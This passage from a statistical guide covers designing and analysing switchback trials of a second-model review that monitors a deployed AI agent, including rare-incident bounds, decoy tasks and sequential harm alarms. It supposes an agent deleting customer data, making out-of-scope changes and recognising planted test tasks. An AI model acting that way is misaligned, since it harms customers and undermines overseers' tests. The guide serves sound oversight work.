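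$$2 \times 2^2 + \frac{8 \times 92}{200} + \frac{4 \times 96}{200} = 8 + 3.7 + 1.9 = 13.6$$

so its standard deviation is about 3.7 points. For an 85% chance of detecting an effect $\Delta$ at the two-sided 5% level, the usual approximation for the number of pairs is

$$\frac{(1.96 + 1.04)^2 \times 13.6}{\Delta^2} = \frac{9 \times 13.6}{16} \approx 7.7$$

The team needs about two more pairs because it has to estimate the standard deviation from the same few differences. The chances below are for a paired t-test, rounded to the nearest five percentage points.

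| Pairs | Weeks | Chance of detecting a 4-point drop | Chance of detecting a 3-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 55% | 35% |
| 8 | 16 | 75% | 50% |
| 10 | 20 | 85% | 60% |
| 16 | 32 | Over 95% | 85% |

With six pairs, the randomization test does worse than the t-test. Its two-sided p-value is below 0.05 only if all six differences have the same sign, and all six favor the review about 41% of the time. With ten pairs, the two tests perform about equally well.

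Adding blocks would help more than grading more tasks per block, since 8 of the 13.6 comes from real variation between weeks. The team should therefore estimate the 2-point figure carefully, using several months of earlier readings. If the true figure is 3 points, the chance of success with ten pairs falls from 85% to about 65%. If neighboring weeks have a correlation of 0.5, pairing removes half the variation between blocks, and eight pairs are enough.

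Randomizing tasks would be much quicker. Each group would need

$$\frac{9 \times (0.08 \times 0.92 + 0.04 \times 0.96)}{0.04^2} = 630$$

tasks, or 1,260 in all, which the agent does in 25 days. That assumes the tasks don't affect each other. If half of the benefit comes through shared code and notes, as in the switchback example, the test would take about 14 weeks and would still miss that half.

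### Incidents too rare to count

Some measures exist to prevent something that may never have happened, such as the agent deleting a customer's data. If each of $n$ independent tasks has probability $p$ of such an incident, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

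In medicine, this is called the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it for suspected side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials.

The rule shows how little a clean record can prove. Even if the 74 clean session-exposures that Aggarwal and Ghalaty counted were independent, they would exclude only rates above 4%. If each of the 11 sessions counts as one trial, the upper limit is 24%.

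*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before interpreting a count of zero. If the example team's checks catch only half the deletions, the limit doubles to $6/n$.

Planning for a count of zero may also be a mistake if some incidents would happen without the agent. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an inhaled painkiller in 1,250 patients. If none had developed liver problems, the researchers could have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases in that population even without the drug, so they added a comparison group. A team whose engineers sometimes delete data by mistake has the same problem if it can't tell whether the agent or an engineer made each deletion.

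Suppose the example agent deletes customer data in one task in 10,000. The ten reviewed weeks contain 3,500 tasks, so even if the review were useless, there would be a 70% chance of seeing no deletions. The team would need 30,000 tasks without a deletion, or 86 weeks, to show that the rate is below one in 10,000. It would need to run the test for about 50 years to have an 80% chance of detecting that the review halves the rate.

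### Near misses and planted cases

The practical alternative is to count near misses, which are more common than the harm and usually come before it. Examples include a destructive command that failed because the agent lacked permission, or a deletion that an engineer reversed from a backup. Near misses could be a hundred times as frequent as real losses.

But the review can change how often a near miss becomes a loss. Suppose there are ten near misses a week without the review, and one in 100 ends in a loss. The review catches the obvious commands and leaves four near misses a week, mostly buried in scripts, and one in 20 of these ends in a loss. Near misses have fallen by 60%, but expected losses have doubled from 0.1 to 0.2 a week.

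The review can also distort the count. If the second model writes the log of suspicious commands, the log will have entries only for on-weeks. The team needs one detector that runs the same way in both conditions.

Planted cases give faster answers. The team could write 100 tasks that tempt the agent to delete records from a decoy database and run each one with and without the review. A fall from 30 deletions to 10 would be convincing evidence about those tasks, but much weaker evidence about real losses if most of them happen during database migrations and no planted task involves one. The agent may also recognize the decoy. Engineers who tune the reviewer on planted cases will make it look better than it is, though keeping some cases hidden from them helps.

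A larger sample doesn't fix a misleading substitute for the true outcome. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) simulated an agent that proposes changes to itself, such as new prompts or tools. Each campaign had ten proposals. Good ones raised the true score by 0.25, and harmful ones lowered it by 0.10. To adopt a proposal, an automated evaluator had to show an improvement of at least 0.05 with statistical confidence.

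When the evaluator overrated every proposal by 0.25, harmful ones seemed to improve the score by 0.15. At least one harmful proposal passed in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns, with either 5,000 or 80,000 measurements per proposal. About three campaigns would contain no harmful proposal by chance, so the rule let one through in almost every campaign that had any.

Lonkar corrects for the evaluator's optimism by scoring a separate sample with both the evaluator and a trusted reference method, then subtracting the upper confidence limit of that optimism. No harmful proposal passed after this correction, but with 5,000 measurements of each kind, the corrected rule accepted only 53% to 76% of the good proposals. The example agent takes 14 weeks to do 5,000 tasks, so a team would have to run such a check offline.

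### Making the off condition safe enough

If the review works, ten weeks without it will let through about 140 out-of-scope changes that it would have prevented. Whether that is acceptable depends on what those changes can damage.

When the current safeguards are too important to remove, the team can compare them with something stricter, so that nobody works with less protection than before. For example, one condition might be the second-model review, and the other the same review plus human approval for any change to deployment settings. This test estimates how much the human approval adds, but it does not measure whether the existing review is worth having.

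The team could also switch the review off only for low-stakes work, such as repositories with no customer data. If that is 60% of the tasks, each block keeps 120 of them, and the test needs 12 pairs instead of ten. The four extra weeks seem a small delay. However, the review would still stop commands in high-stakes tasks during off-weeks, and the agent's notes about those stopped commands could make the estimated effect too small. The estimate also might not apply to the high-stakes work, which the team cares about most.

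Whatever the team chooses, it should set a harm limit that ends an off-block early. Shamseer, Sampson and colleagues (2015) explain in *CONSORT extension for reporting N-of-1 trials (CENT) 2015* that stopping early in an n-of-1 trial usually means ending one treatment period while the patient continues to the next. The example team can do the same by switching the review back on for the rest of the week, counting the week as off in the analysis, and resuming the original schedule on Saturday.

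### Looking at the results before the end

Most teams will want to look at the results every week, and many will stop the test when they like what they see. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes this as the normal way to monitor deployed agents, with a team watching a reliability dashboard and shipping when the number looks good enough. An ordinary test has a 5% false-positive rate only if the team looks once, at a preset time. With ten evenly spaced looks, the rate is about 19%.

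In *Anytime-valid inference in N-of-1 trials*, Malenica, Guo and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 trials of a useless treatment and ran a t-test after every block. After six blocks, about 60% of the trials had produced a false positive. Repeated testing can't fully explain this, because six tests with a 5% error rate each would produce a false positive in at most 30% of trials. The individual tests must also have had error rates above 5%, probably because they treated correlated readings within a block as independent.

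A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each look, that has at least a 95% chance of containing the true effect at every look. The team can then stop whenever it likes. For an experiment that assigns each block by coin toss, let $d_j$ be twice the reading in block $j$ if the measure was on and minus twice the reading if it was off. The interval that Malenica and colleagues derive is centered on $\bar d_k$, the average of these values over the first $k$ blocks:

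$$\bar d_k \pm \frac{\sqrt{V_k \ln(\eta^2 V_k/\alpha^2)}}{k}, \qquad V_k = d_1^2 + \dots + d_k^2 + \frac{1}{\eta^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is 0.05, and $\eta$ is a constant that the team picks beforehand to make the interval narrowest at a particular trial length. The guarantee is approximate in short trials.

This freedom makes the interval wider. In the example, the interval after 20 weeks would be about plus or minus 5 points, even after subtracting the pre-trial failure rate from each reading to reduce noise, compared with plus or minus 2.6 for the ordinary interval from ten pairs. A team relying on the sequence would need about 31 weeks for an even chance of detecting the 4-point effect. In Malenica and colleagues' simulation of a real effect, trials stopped after about 32 blocks on average.

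Confidence sequences are much better at catching disasters. In *Design-Based Confidence Sequences*, Ham, Lindon and colleagues (2022) developed them for experiments at Netflix and found that one harmful test on 30,000 people could have stopped after the first 100. Their method remains valid when conditions drift or effects carry over, but without further assumptions it estimates only Bojinov and Shephard's narrower effect, the effect of one more period of treatment.

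A sensible plan for the example team is therefore to test for benefit only once, after 20 weeks, but to monitor for harm continuously, because stopping early for harm can't create a false claim of benefit.

For the harm limit, the team can use an e-process, which works like a betting account. Suppose the limit is a 15% chance of an out-of-scope change on each task. The account starts at 1. Each out-of-scope change doubles it, and each clean task multiplies it by 0.70/0.85, or about 0.82. At exactly 15%, the expected multiplier is

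$$0.15 \times 2 + 0.85 \times \frac{0.70}{0.85} = 1$$

and at lower rates it is less than 1. An account that isn't expected to grow rarely becomes large. As *CELEUS* (2026) puts the general rule, raising an alarm when the balance reaches $1/\alpha$ gives a false-alarm probability of at most $\alpha$, however often anyone looks.

With ten off-blocks, the team can restart the account for each one and set the alarm at 200, which keeps the total false-alarm risk to at most 5%. If the failure rate jumped to 30% at the start of a block, the alarm would typically sound after about 75 tasks, or a day and a half. A jump on the fourth day would take much longer to detect, because three days without a jump would have almost emptied the account. If the team instead splits the opening balance into seven parts and starts one each day, the alarm takes about two days to sound, whichever day the jump happens.

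The 15% limit has to hold for each task's chance of failure, given everything that has happened so far. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* warns that an average isn't enough. Suppose a server is broken in 15% of weeks, and every task fails in those weeks and none fail in the others. The long-run failure rate is exactly at the limit, but in a broken week the account passes 200 after eight tasks. That is the right response for a safety alarm, but it doesn't show that the long-run average exceeds 15%.

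*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) recommends methods like these for systems whose true outcomes arrive late, though its own evaluation uses fixed thresholds. The example team has a similar delay, because its blinded graders don't start until the trial ends. An automatic check can supply data for the alarm in the meantime, as long as the graders don't see its output.

### When people avoid one condition

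Randomization can't help if people keep certain tasks out of the experiment. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) had this problem when it measured whether AI tools speed up experienced programmers. In its 2025 trial, developers (16, according to Fortune) submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%).

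METR (2026) describes repeating the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, time per task fell by 18% among the ten returning developers (from a 38% fall to a 9% rise) and by 4% among the 47 new ones (from a 15% fall to a 9% rise). But some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from \$150 to \$50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. METR thinks the results probably underestimate the speedup and are only very weak evidence of its size.

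Holding back a task before the random draw leaves the comparison fair for the remaining tasks, but those tasks are no longer typical. Abandoning a task after the draw is worse, because it makes the two groups different. Some developers in METR's study did that too, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition.

The example team's engineers might avoid giving the agent risky jobs when they think the review is off. In the earlier figures, the rate of out-of-scope changes was 5% in bug fixes and 14% in refactoring, and refactoring was a third of the work. If engineers withhold half their refactoring in off-weeks, the off-week rate falls from 8% to 6.8%. The review would then seem to lower the rate by 2.8 percentage points instead of 4, and the chance of detecting any effect with ten pairs would drop below 60%.

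Besides hiding the schedule, the team can ask engineers to put every job in a queue before the week's setting takes effect, then count the jobs that never reach the agent. METR announced in February 2026 that it was changing its design, and its options include fixed tasks, shorter and better-paid experiments, and assigning each developer to one condition throughout. Fixed tasks, run as paired reruns, would suit the example team as a supplement. Assigning each of the team's engineers to one condition wouldn't work, because they share one codebase.

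### Registering and reporting the test

Preregistration means recording the hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting data. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that experiments on AI agents need it more than most research because there are so many defensible ways to run them. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of one experiment to test whether language models show anchoring, a human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. The versions differed in choices such as the model, the prompt and the treatment of outliers. Some showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robust finding.

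The economist John Horton and colleagues object that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easy to keep trying until something works. That argument fits paired reruns well, since a team can repeat them overnight with a different prompt. A 20-week live trial is hard to repeat, so the risk there is more in the analysis. For example, a team that tests five unrelated outcomes at the 5% level has a 23% chance of at least one false positive.

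Researchers can also try many versions and register only the one that worked. Vaccaro's template therefore includes a question about how many prompts and models they tried first. A team could still lie, but an honest one would have to disclose, for example, that it chose the reviewer's prompt from 15 candidates because that one blocked the most.

For the example team, the registered plan should include:

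- the exact versions of the agent's model, the reviewing model and any model that grades the work
- the full text of their instructions
- the random schedule, in a sealed file
- the analysis code, after a trial run on invented data
- rules for foreseeable problems, such as repeating a pair if a vendor replaces either model halfway through

Vaccaro recommends a public registry. A company that can't publish its instructions can still get most of the protection by giving a dated copy to someone outside the team.

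The closest guidance on the trial itself is *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). Its 33 guidelines include choosing a single primary outcome, measuring harms the same way in both conditions, analyzing results by assigned condition, and setting thresholds for stopping in advance. It covers experiments on how AI affects people, so a team testing a guardrail has to adapt it. Nobody has yet checked whether following it improves research.

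Its recommended threshold for new causal claims, p < 0.005, would change the example plan considerably. The randomization test can't reach that threshold with fewer than nine pairs, and an 85% chance of success would take about 17 pairs, or 34 weeks. The stricter threshold is reasonable for a published claim that other companies will rely on, but 0.05 is probably enough for a team deciding whether to keep a review it can remove next month.

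Medicine has separate checklists for planning and reporting n-of-1 trials. *N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research* explains that SPENT covers protocols, CENT covers results, and the two use matching wording. *CONSORT 2025 statement*, the updated general standard for reporting trials, advises researchers to keep using the existing extensions for now.

Under CENT, a report should give the planned sequence of periods, the actual sequence and the reasons for any difference. Shamseer and colleagues show the need for such a checklist with a review of 100 published reports, in which 79% didn't identify a primary outcome, 64% didn't state whether any harm had occurred, and 91% didn't state whether the researchers had assessed carryover.

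The AI guidelines also include a template that limits a stated result to the people, tasks and period studied. The example team might write, "In our deployment, adding the second-model review to existing safeguards lowered the share of Tuesday-to-Friday tasks with an out-of-scope change by 4 percentage points (95% interval 1.4 to 6.6) over 20 weeks."

### Writing the decision as a rule

Lonkar proposes an explicit decision rule for accepting an update. For at least one main objective, the lower confidence limit on the improvement must clear a preset margin. No protected capability may worsen by more than its own preset amount, again judged by the confidence limit. The update must also pass fixed checks, such as limits on permissions. Before it becomes permanent, it runs on a small share of live work, with written stop conditions and a named authority who can end the trial. If the result is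 inconclusive, the old version stays in place.

If the team set a margin of one point for the review, the whole 95% interval would have to lie beyond a one-point reduction. With a true reduction of 4 points, ten pairs would meet that standard only about 63% of the time, and the team would need 16 pairs for an 85% chance. The margin is worth the extra weeks if the review is expensive, because a half-point drop wouldn't justify the cost even if it were certain.

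The rule also covers repeated attempts. Suppose the team keeps rewriting the reviewer's instructions and tests each version separately. If ten useless versions each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. Lonkar requires fresh data for every version and gives version $j$ a share $6/(\pi^2 j^2)$ of the total error budget. These shares never add up to more than 1, however many versions the team tests. Out of a 5% budget, the first version gets 3%, the second 0.8% and the tenth 0.03%. A team with many ideas should therefore screen them on paired reruns and save the live trial for the best one.

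Lonkar has tried the rule only in simulation, and points out that restoring an earlier configuration can't reverse everything the agent has done in outside systems. In a trial of the review, some actions the agent takes during the off-weeks may also be irreversible, so the team should decide which actions to prevent in both conditions before it draws the first block.
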